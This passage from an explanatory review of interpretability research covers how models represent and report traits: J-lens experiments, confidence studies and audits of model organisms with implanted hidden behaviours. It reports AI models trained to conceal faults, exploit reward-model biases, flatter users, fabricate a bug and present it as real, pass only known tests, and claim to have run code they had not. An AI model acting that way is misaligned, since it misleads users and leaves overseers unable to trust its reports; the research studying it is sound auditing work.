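| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |
| The rest, with the word directions clamped | 0% |

The small J-space part therefore influences the report far more than the rest does when the two changes are scaled to equal size. This scaling favours the J-space part. It has 6.5% of the vector's squared length, and so about 25% of its length (the square root of 0.065), while the rest has about 97%. Scaling them equally makes the J-space part almost four times as strong, relative to the rest, as it is in the original vector. The experiment compares the effects of equal changes in the two directions, which may differ from their contributions in ordinary use.

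The zero in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The clamp covered every position and layer, and near the end of the network a word's J-lens vector is almost identical to its output direction. Clamping along that vector in those layers keeps the word's score close to its original value, whatever route the effect took.

An experiment on reasoning avoids this second problem because the word the researchers manipulated was not the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed the answer to 6, although neither animal appeared in the prompt or the output. For 90 such questions, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. Swapping the J-space part of this vector changed the answer to fit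 the new concept on 61% of trials, about the same as swapping pure J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest of the vector succeeded on 28% of trials, and this rate fell to 6% when the researchers clamped the word directions for the intermediate concept.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the vector for "ant" worked only because it already contained some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

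But many swaps fail. The researchers also replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved words whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap, especially numbers. Either the model was handling these concepts outside the J-space, or its representation of them didn't match the vector for the word. If swapping "impulsive" for "cautious" didn't change what a model said about Mara, the same two explanations would be possible.

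### Naming an injected thought

In the next test, the report was about the model itself. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it detected. They had implanted nothing, but when they started its reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the thought it was most likely to name was "elephant". The word had already appeared in the J-lens readout while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model was taking its answer from the J-space at those earlier positions.

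The researchers then injected the J-lens vector of a chosen word while the model read the question, and the model named that word in most trials. Injecting only the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well at its best strength. The rest of the vector produced few reports even at strengths several times higher, and almost none when they clamped the word directions.

The information also had to travel from the question to the reply. Attention heads carry information between token positions, and the researchers identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best amplified and copied J-lens vectors. Disabling these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

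These results show that an earlier activation can affect a later self-report. They don't show that the model notices when something unusual happens, since it would name an elephant even without an injection. Like the steered self-ratings, they also don't show how often the model's ordinary states affect its self-reports this way.

The split could help explain Ferrara's finding that models acted on a pain direction without reporting pain. Perhaps most of that direction lay outside the J-space. Researchers could test this by separately injecting the parts of the direction inside and outside the J-space. However, Ferrara studied other models, whose J-spaces may not behave like Claude's.

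### Tasks that ignore the word

If the J-space has a special role in report, changing it should leave some other uses of the same information intact. A test of this prediction included the Spanish passage that Claude identified as French after a swap but continued in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or required a fact about it. For example, when asked for the pre-euro currency of a country where people speak the language, the model switched its answer from the peseta to the franc. But when a passage contained an inserted French sentence, the model still detected the change of language, even though the swap should have made the surrounding text seem French too.

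The researchers made these swaps only at the question's tokens. The activations at the passage's tokens still carried its Spanish wording, and the model could have used them to continue the text. This may explain part of the difference between the tasks.

The line-length experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the swap covered every position. For its eleven passages, the model was also asked for only the first letter of a line's length. The swap changed that answer from "F" to "S", so it affected reasoning with a number that the model never stated. The line breaks did not move, but this is less informative because number words were almost absent from the readout while the model continued the text, so the swap exchanged two amounts close to zero. The result supports the claim that the model tracks line length outside the J-space. It is a poor test of what happens when a word is present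 but unused, and the Spanish passages test that better.

A broader experiment removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, whatever they represented. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Sentiment classification is a form of report, but the researchers spared any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, which would usually protect the answer itself. The experiment therefore shows more about silent reasoning than about report. A model's answer about Mara could rely on either a quick classification or several steps of inference, and ablation would affect the two differently.

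### Is the advantage built in?

The J-lens chooses directions for their effect on what the model says, so it is unsurprising that adding the direction for "Rugby" makes the model say "rugby". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that some link with verbal report is expected from the way the method is constructed. The comparison between 88% and 5% is therefore weaker evidence for a special reporting system than it first appears.

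Some of the selectivity results are harder to explain this way. Swapping the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" turns "Peseta" into "Franc" and "García Márquez" into "Hugo", although nothing in the vectors' definition implies that it should. The model must be using the swapped information to find another answer. The experiment with spiders and ants also supports this, and its timing makes it unlikely that the vectors simply contained the answers.

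The unchanged Spanish continuation is weaker evidence. There is no particular reason why a vector chosen because it promotes the word "French" should also promote French prose, so we would expect the continuation to stay in Spanish even without a special reporting system. The result does rule out the idea that these swaps disrupt everything the model writes.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that the J-space is privileged for report, but barely weakens the claim that Claude uses J-lens directions in reasoning. A fairer comparison with the rest of the concept vector would search that remainder for the direction with the strongest effect on the report, then test that direction on new prompts. The remainder includes everything else that happened to differ between one concept and the average of the others, so irrelevant directions could mask a single direction that strongly affects the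 report.

### What two neuroscientists made of it

Global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness, inspired the J-space experiments. According to the theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious and specialized, and a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for speech, reasoning and action. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, wrote a commentary on the experiments, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the J-space finding a landmark and accept many of the parallels between J-space and a global workspace. They find it especially notable that the structure emerged from training without anyone designing it.

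Dehaene and Naccache also note differences between Claude and the human brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace active through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. They think the J-space results do not yet fully demonstrate that information enters the model's workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in people. They add that a conversation leaves no lasting memory in Claude's connections, and they doubt that Claude has a sense of a continuous self. Even if an injected thought is accessible in their sense, it falls well short of a trait that persists between conversations.

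Following one of their suggestions, the researchers ran a further test of verbal report. They gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the implied concept or a different one from the same category. Ablating the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the later J-space layers made the model less likely to name that concept under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier J-space layers barely affected naming when the model was asked for the implied concept, but made it name that concept about five times as often when asked for a different one. The same word direction therefore had different roles at different depths. A researcher who ablated "impulsive" only in the earlier layers, and asked only for Mara's main trait, might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using it.

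Dehaene and Naccache also compare models' self-reports with those of people, who often give sincere but false explanations of how they reached a decision. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a language model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. A model might thus correctly name a concept active inside it and still be wrong about why it behaved as it did.

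The commentary is expert criticism, but it isn't an independent replication. Its authors exchanged drafts and ideas with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic project, while the work was still changing. They also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with their first draft.

### Honesty after reflection training

None of the swaps so far involved a lasting trait. The nearest case is an experiment that made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest without showing it examples of honest behaviour in the situations later used to test it. The researchers proceeded as follows:

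1. They had the model work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

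They called this counterfactual reflection training because nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. They wanted to find out whether learning what to say if asked would change how the model behaved without being asked.

One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The model had to write a progress report, and another language model scored the report's dishonesty from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. It also made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appear in the J-lens readout before the model began its report.

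The researchers then ablated 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, which reduced its gap with the original model from 0.18 to 0.03. The original model's score stayed at 0.25, so the ablation didn't simply make any model more dishonest.

A second test gave less clear results. In 100 role-plays, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees.

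| Average score | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug, no ablation | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabricated bug, 176 directions ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-play, no ablation | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive role-play, 63 directions ablated | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the role-plays, ablation made both models more deceptive, and the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the effect of training survived, either in words not on the researchers' list or outside the J-space. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait's internal direction persisted when they barred the trait's name from the output.

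The fabricated-bug test is good evidence that the ethical word directions contributed to the trained model's honesty in that situation, but weaker evidence that the model represents itself as honest. The word "ethical" might describe the model's character, but it could also describe the fabrication, the choice the model faced or the kind of reflection it had learned to write. The experiment measured what the model did and did not test whether it considered itself honest. The training changed the weights, and the ablation showed that this change affected behaviour partly through activations in the current text.

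In a separate experiment, the researchers asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness, then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote fluently but used far less language about feelings and experience. The same happened when they described another person waiting for bad news. The J-space evidently supports this way of writing in general, so its influence on a model's self-description is not evidence that it contains a representation specific to the model.

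### Two slots for two characters

Probes can also decode information about characters in a story from a place that the model doesn't use for answering. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites a demonstration of this by Bogdan and Lindsey, who trained probes on the activation at a single token to separate the attributes of the character that the text is currently describing from those of the character it described just before. Both were decodable, and they occupied largely perpendicular sets of directions, which the researchers called the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

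Suppose a story describes impulsive Mara and then her cautious brother, and, for simplicity, that each slot holds one number. The activation at Mara's tokens has +2 in the current slot. The activation at her brother's tokens has −2 in the current slot and +2 in the prior slot. A probe can therefore decode Mara's impulsiveness at her brother's tokens as well as at her own.

The model used the prior slot for relations between neighbouring characters, such as who came after Alice in the story, and for detecting conflicts between them. It used only the current slot to answer explicit questions, such as whether anyone in the story was tall or what the tall character was called. The answer could also be decoded from the prior slot, but that copy didn't contribute to the report.

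In the example, ablating the prior slot at the brother's tokens should therefore leave the model's answer about Mara unchanged, since the model can presumably retrieve the trait from her own tokens. Someone who tried only this intervention might wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on any representation of her impulsiveness, when they had tested only one copy.

Keeping a single active slot for questions also makes it harder to interpret sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which require a reader to connect "food" with two people and two actions at once. Open-weight models did little better than chance on such sentences. Recent frontier models could interpret them, so they may have other ways of tracking who has which attribute, and the slot results may not fully apply to them.

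### Confidence before the question

Position also mattered in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a model works out its confidence when asked or beforehand. The researchers showed the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer.

The decisive test steered the activation at the line break right after the answer. That activation couldn't depend on the request for a rating, which came later in the prompt. Steering it towards high or low confidence still moved the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model first stores its confidence in the activations near the answer and then retrieves it for the report.

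Steering the token immediately after the line break did not affect the rating, although probes could decode confidence there too. Just before the answer began, a probe explained about 20% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break, but none of the researchers' interventions at that position affected the rating.

The activation at the line break might have carried the content of the answer instead of the model's confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues replaced that activation with one from a different question. The model's confidence rating rose when it had been confident about the other question and fell when it had been unsure. Replacements from questions with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the activation must have carried some information about confidence.

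Their results also suggest that a model may use a representation even when blocking one route from it has no visible effect. In a longer prompt, stopping the last token from reading the line break directly was no more likely to change the rating than a control was. In a shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control. The information in the longer prompt had probably reached the last token through the many tokens in between.

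This seems to conflict with Martorell and Bianchi's finding that ratings of wellbeing and similar states were only weakly connected to activations before the question. But the two studies used different models and asked about different things. A model may routinely assess an answer as soon as it has given one, but have no comparable reason to assess its own happiness. Researchers have to test separately for each trait whether a report draws on something computed earlier.

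### Reporting a value and reasoning with it

In the J-space experiments, the same word directions affected both what Claude reported and what it inferred, but the two can also differ. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied statements such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found directions in three families of open-weight models that determine which of the two colours the model reads out. Directions trained on one kind of context, such as a belief, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past. This matters for traits because a story may say that Mara is impulsive while her employer believes she is careful. A probe that detects "careful" has found one of the values in the text, which may not be the one the model would give as Mara's real character.

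The researchers found the directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions while keeping the model's weights fixed. At each step, they copy the part of an activation along those directions from one context into another, and training rewards directions that make the model give the first context's answer. The method selects directions by their effect on the output, whereas a probe only has to predict a label.

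In one task, an object's colour determined who should receive it. The researchers could ask the model to report the colour or to name the recipient, which requires reasoning from the colour. They found separate sets of directions for reporting and reasoning. Changing the reasoning set altered the model's conclusion about the recipient independently of the colour it reported.

A search of this kind can find directions that control an answer even though the model doesn't normally use them. Steele and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing only a few straight directions and comparing them with random ones. Separate directions for report and reasoning could still have a common source. In the main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36, where a model may already be preparing its output. The directions could be separate there even if earlier layers contained a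 single representation of the colour.

The same design could test a decoded trait. After the story about Mara, a researcher could ask whether she is impulsive and, separately, whether a friend should trust her to save for a shared holiday. If changing the trait direction altered only the advice about the holiday, the model would be using the information without reporting it, and a researcher who asked only the first question would miss this.

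## Tests on models with a known hidden trait

When a method finds no sign of impulsiveness in a model, either the method has failed or the model isn't impulsive, and researchers usually can't tell which. To find out, they can train the trait into a copy of the model and apply the method to both versions. This shows whether the method misses the trait in the trained copy or falsely detects it in the original.

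Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted behaviour a model organism. Many model organisms come from AI safety research, where researchers worry that a model might behave badly and conceal it. Some have behaviours that resemble personality traits, such as flattery. Others have much narrower habits, such as answering in French after a code word.

### Describing a learned tendency

The simplest test is to ask the model about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a pattern of behaviour without stating it. In some settings, the models could describe the pattern. For example, a model fine-tuned on rash decisions, none of them labelled as rash, might call itself impulsive. Such a model can't simply be repeating a description from its fine-tuning data.

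Later studies cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* suggest a fairly simple mechanism. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and this can work like adding the same vector to the activations for every text. In one study, a single steering vector reproduced the full effect of fine-tuning on self-description. A vector for impulsiveness would then be present when someone asks the model about impulsiveness. But it might also affect what the model says about anyone, as Ferrara's pain direction did when a steered model judged a neutral passage. Asking the model to describe another assistant would show whether it attributes impulsiveness only to itself.

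Self-reports become much less reliable when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger. Suppose a model acts impulsively only when the prompt contains a code word. A question without the code word may leave the source of the behaviour inactive, and the model will then describe its usual, cautious behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* includes three models whose bad habits had generalised beyond their training examples but still depended on context. None of them reported its habit correctly without further training.

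### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted each of 14 behaviours by two methods and combined each method with two strengths of concealment training. The behaviours belong to the persona of a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. During testing, the model's instructions identify it as PRISM-4 but don't mention the behaviour. Some of the behaviours are trait-like, such as flattering users or deferring to them when they are wrong. One appears only with Anthropic researchers, to whom the model gives nothing but positive feedback.

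The two methods of implanting a behaviour differ in whether the training text describes it:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trains on 6,000 conversations. In half of them the assistant shows the behaviour, and the rest are ordinary.
- **Documents.** The model trains on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

After this training, the models often confessed when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. A simpler explanation for the document-trained models is that they were repeating what they had read about PRISM-4. Confessions from demonstration-trained models are closer to what Betley and colleagues found.

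The researchers gave every model further training against disclosure, in a milder or a stronger form, because a model that confesses is a poor stand-in for one that hides its faults. The models then confessed much less often but still showed their behaviours. Even after this training, models trained on documents confessed more often than those trained on demonstrations.

An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Three of these tools changed how the model produced text. With text completion, the model continued raw text outside the chat format. With user-turn sampling, it wrote the user's next message. With prefilling, the investigator supplied the first words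 of the model's reply. Each of the three was tested both with prompts the investigator wrote itself and with a varied set written by a helper model.

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
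| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The type of model mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stronger form. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's flattery may well produce another such document when it continues a text, whereas demonstration-trained models learned no description of the trait. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the description was available in the document-trained models' weights, and an unfinished document was a better cue for it than a question.

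Five tools used the models' activations: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and Activation Oracles. On document-trained models with milder concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the same milder concealment training. With stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

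These figures don't directly measure how much information each tool revealed, because they also depend on how well the investigator used it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

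The success rates are also a poor measure of false alarms, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses didn't lower the score if the tenth was right. This matters because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Some apparent false alarms could also be correct, since Llama may have had quirks before anyone implanted a behaviour.

### Asking questions about activations

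In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations in ordinary language, whereas a probe detects one property and a lens produces single words.

An Oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researcher records activations from that model and gives the Oracle a question with one placeholder token for each activation. After the Oracle's second layer, each recorded activation v is added to the Oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

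h_new = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing by |v| removes the length of the recorded activation, so the Oracle receives only its direction.

The Oracles were trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions (such as what tone an assistant had been told to adopt), answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. All the training activations came from the original models, so the Oracles had no training on implanted secrets.

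Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The Oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.
- A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions without revealing them. The Oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations.
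- Other versions of Gemma answered as if the user were of a particular gender but denied knowing it. The Oracle again did better than earlier methods that used activations.

The coded instruction was in the prompt, but the secret words and the user's gender came only from fine-tuning. The Oracle's correct answers about them are therefore evidence that the weights held the information and that it reached the activations. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that the information was absent, because the Oracle failed to name the secret word about four times in five. On one of the three tasks, the Oracle also did worse than a method that only used prompts, such as having the model finish a user message that began "The secret is".

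### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

An Oracle still needs a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the result close to the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

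FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

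The resulting descriptions sometimes include traits of people in the text, such as a user's occupation. The researchers also tested NLAs on a model organism with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it to exploit invented biases in a reward model, the program that scores a model's replies during training, and to conceal this. Automated investigators with an NLA found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than investigators with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing its training data.

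### Whose knowledge the description contains

Oracles and verbalizers are complete language models, so a fluent description might come from their own general knowledge. Implanted secrets partly answer this objection, because an Oracle could not have learned from its training that a particular Gemma model was hiding the word "moon". It might still guess a common word by chance, which researchers can check by asking it the same question about a Gemma model without a secret.

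The objection is harder to answer for NLAs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is softening bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction score much.

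A two-number example shows how this could affect traits. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how much anxiety there is in a conversation, and the second is +1 if the user is anxious and −1 if the assistant is. The mean activation is (0, 0), and the current one is (6, 1). From the description "the assistant is anxious", the reconstructor produces (6, −1). The squared error is 4, compared with 37 for guessing the mean, so the reconstruction scores 1 − 4/37, or 89%, even though the description attributes the user's anxiety to the assistant.

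*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested the objection experimentally. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another that started from deliberately false summaries. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the first (0.70), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were plausible. Both NLAs tended to identify the final token correctly, which may have been most of what the reconstructor needed. An NLA trained only on the part of the summary about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

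These NLAs were small, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's general theme were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the invented details and recommend relying on themes that recur across several tokens. They also found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims may just be closer to the activation, and that the deleted claims described the text, not what the model was doing with it.

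Interventions provide a better reply. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalized, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the effect is unlikely to come from promoting particular words.

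This is good evidence that the description picked out something the model uses. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the model might have responded the same way whether the activation held a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. A description that calls the model anxious would need a similar test, and a check on whether the anxiety is the model's or someone else's.

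### Training a model to report on itself

Researchers can train an adapter that makes the model describe itself, instead of using a second model. The adapter might either retrieve an existing representation of the trait or teach the model to name the trait.

The self-report adapter from *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, called SAR, requires the model's fine-tuning data. The researchers find a behaviour direction by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral prompts from its average on the fine-tuning prompts. They then train the adapter on general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about the model's replies. Training pushes the activations towards this direction while the model answers. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of performing it.

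One test compared SAR with Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many model organisms and applies it to new ones. It covered seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one without. The hit rate was the share of 100 questions for which at least one of five answers named the right behaviour. SAR averaged 66% and Introspection Adapters 39%. This measure is generous, because if each answer were independently right only 20% of the time, the hit rate would still be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Invented behaviours appeared in 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of those from Introspection Adapters.

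SAR seems to draw on information in the model. Replacing the behaviour direction with a random one eliminated correct reports. The researchers also applied SAR at several points while a model was learning to answer in French after a code word. The hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model had learned most of the habit and above 0.50 afterwards. A method that only summarised the training data could have reported the habit from the start.

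However, these results don't show that the model could already name its behaviour. The behaviour direction changes as the model learns, so reports could track learning even if the adapter created the connection between the direction and the words. In the one case the researchers tried, steering the model along the same directions without training an adapter did not reproduce the effect. Most likely, the information was already in the model, but the model had to learn how to report it.

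Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an adapter that reviews a model's response. The adapter is off until the model has finished writing, so it can't affect the response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example reviews with access to the instructions that had produced each response. The researchers then tested the adapter on a copy of the model organism that exploits invented reward-model biases.

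| Reviewer | Flagged when a bias was exploited | Flagged when the response was clean |
|---|---|---|
| Model organism without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Model organism with the adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |

Half of the responses in this test exploited a bias. If one in a hundred did, the same rates would produce about 97 correct flags and 465 false ones in 10,000 responses, so only about 17% of the flags would be correct.

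Dietz and colleagues conclude that the adapter gives access to hidden knowledge. Some of the written reviews support this by naming the invented biases, which were absent from the adapter's training data. The model could even list several of them in an empty conversation. The adapter must therefore have retrieved this knowledge from the model organism's weights. The adapter itself added a tendency to review responses honestly and a format for doing so.

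It is less clear that the adapter read the model's motives from its activations. A reviewer given the list of biases could find them from the response alone. Ordinary Llama flagged nearly half of the exploiting responses without the list, so some of the signs were visible in the text. Giving Llama the list would show how many more it could flag from the text. A version of the adapter that left the activations from the original response unchanged had an overall accuracy of 84.8% to 87.3%, compared with 96.0%. We would expect the opposite if the adapter mainly relied on a record of the motive in those activations, though the restriction may also have made it harder to train.

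### Words in the J-lens

The J-lens works without an adapter and without asking the model a question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its readouts from two models trained to misbehave. The readouts included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to satisfy biases in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code.

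These words are useful clues, but none of them names a lasting trait. "Trick" might describe the code the model is writing, and "bias" might refer to a topic it learned about in training. The researchers also knew what they had trained into the models, which makes suggestive words easier to notice. A stricter test would mix these readouts with ones from ordinary models and give them to someone who didn't know which model produced each one.

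The lens can also help explain why a tendency fails to appear. In safety tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", indicating that the model had recognized the situation as artificial. Ablating those representations revealed hidden malicious tendencies. A researcher looking only at the model's behaviour in the test could have concluded that it had no such tendencies.

### Implanted and naturally occurring traits

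Results from model organisms apply to ordinary models only if implanted traits resemble traits that arise unintentionally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, so implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. To reduce this problem, the training data for the Gemma models with secret words and assumed genders was 90% ordinary chat. Document training also helps the researcher by supplying a ready-made description of the trait, whereas a naturally occurring trait may be spread across many examples, none of which names it.

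One method has worked on both kinds of behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measured how easily a model learns a behaviour when training can change only a small fraction of the available weights. They compared the result with unrestricted training:

recovered score = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

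If the model already has the tendency, a small change should be enough to bring it out, and the score should be high.

The first test used five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had a hidden tendency, such as recommending impulsive quick fixes, that appeared only when it was told in its instructions that nobody would review its replies. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the tendencies failed to distinguish the two models in each pair, but limited training distinguished them in all five pairs. Limited training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B.

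One naturally occurring trait is Qwen3.6-35B's habit of sometimes claiming to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter's weights gave a recovered score of 0.64 for this habit. The score was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. A comparison between models helps to rule out the explanation that the scores differ because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. Gemma3-27b, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so more easily than two other models that don't.

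These results suggest that implanted and natural tendencies can leave a similar readiness to learn in the weights. They don't show that either has a dedicated representation, or that the model can name it. Kane and colleagues chose natural behaviours that other researchers had already discovered, and did not establish how often the method misses a tendency or detects one that isn't there.

Researchers can sometimes work out the correct explanation for a behaviour that arose naturally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and found that some prompts had been translated into English while their replies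 remained in the original language. A hidden motive in an ordinary model may have no such identifiable source, and researchers would then have nothing comparable to check a description against.

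## What a claim that a trait is not stored requires

Suppose a researcher gives a model the story about Mara, asks 300 times for a description of her and never gets the word "impulsive". By the rule of three, the model probably uses the word in less than about 1% of its replies to that prompt. The model may still have stored Mara's impulsiveness. It might describe her as "rash", name the trait in reply to a different question, or use the information without ever naming it.

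To support a claim that a trait is not stored, a researcher has to specify whether the information is missing from the weights or from the activations at a particular layer and position. A positive control, in which the trait is certainly present at a similar strength, has to show that the method could have found it. The search should include several cues and several types of reader, with enough data to detect a weak signal. An intervention can then test whether the model uses information that none of the readers detected.

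### Activations preserve the text

In one sense, information about a character in the text is almost never missing from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It can't be zero for all weights, because for any two prompts, some weights give different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the set with probability one, and training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it. The researchers also made billions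 of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

They then used this property to recover text. Given the activations at every position in one layer, their algorithm tries vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation. The last activation alone also determines the text, but they left finding an efficient way to recover the text from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

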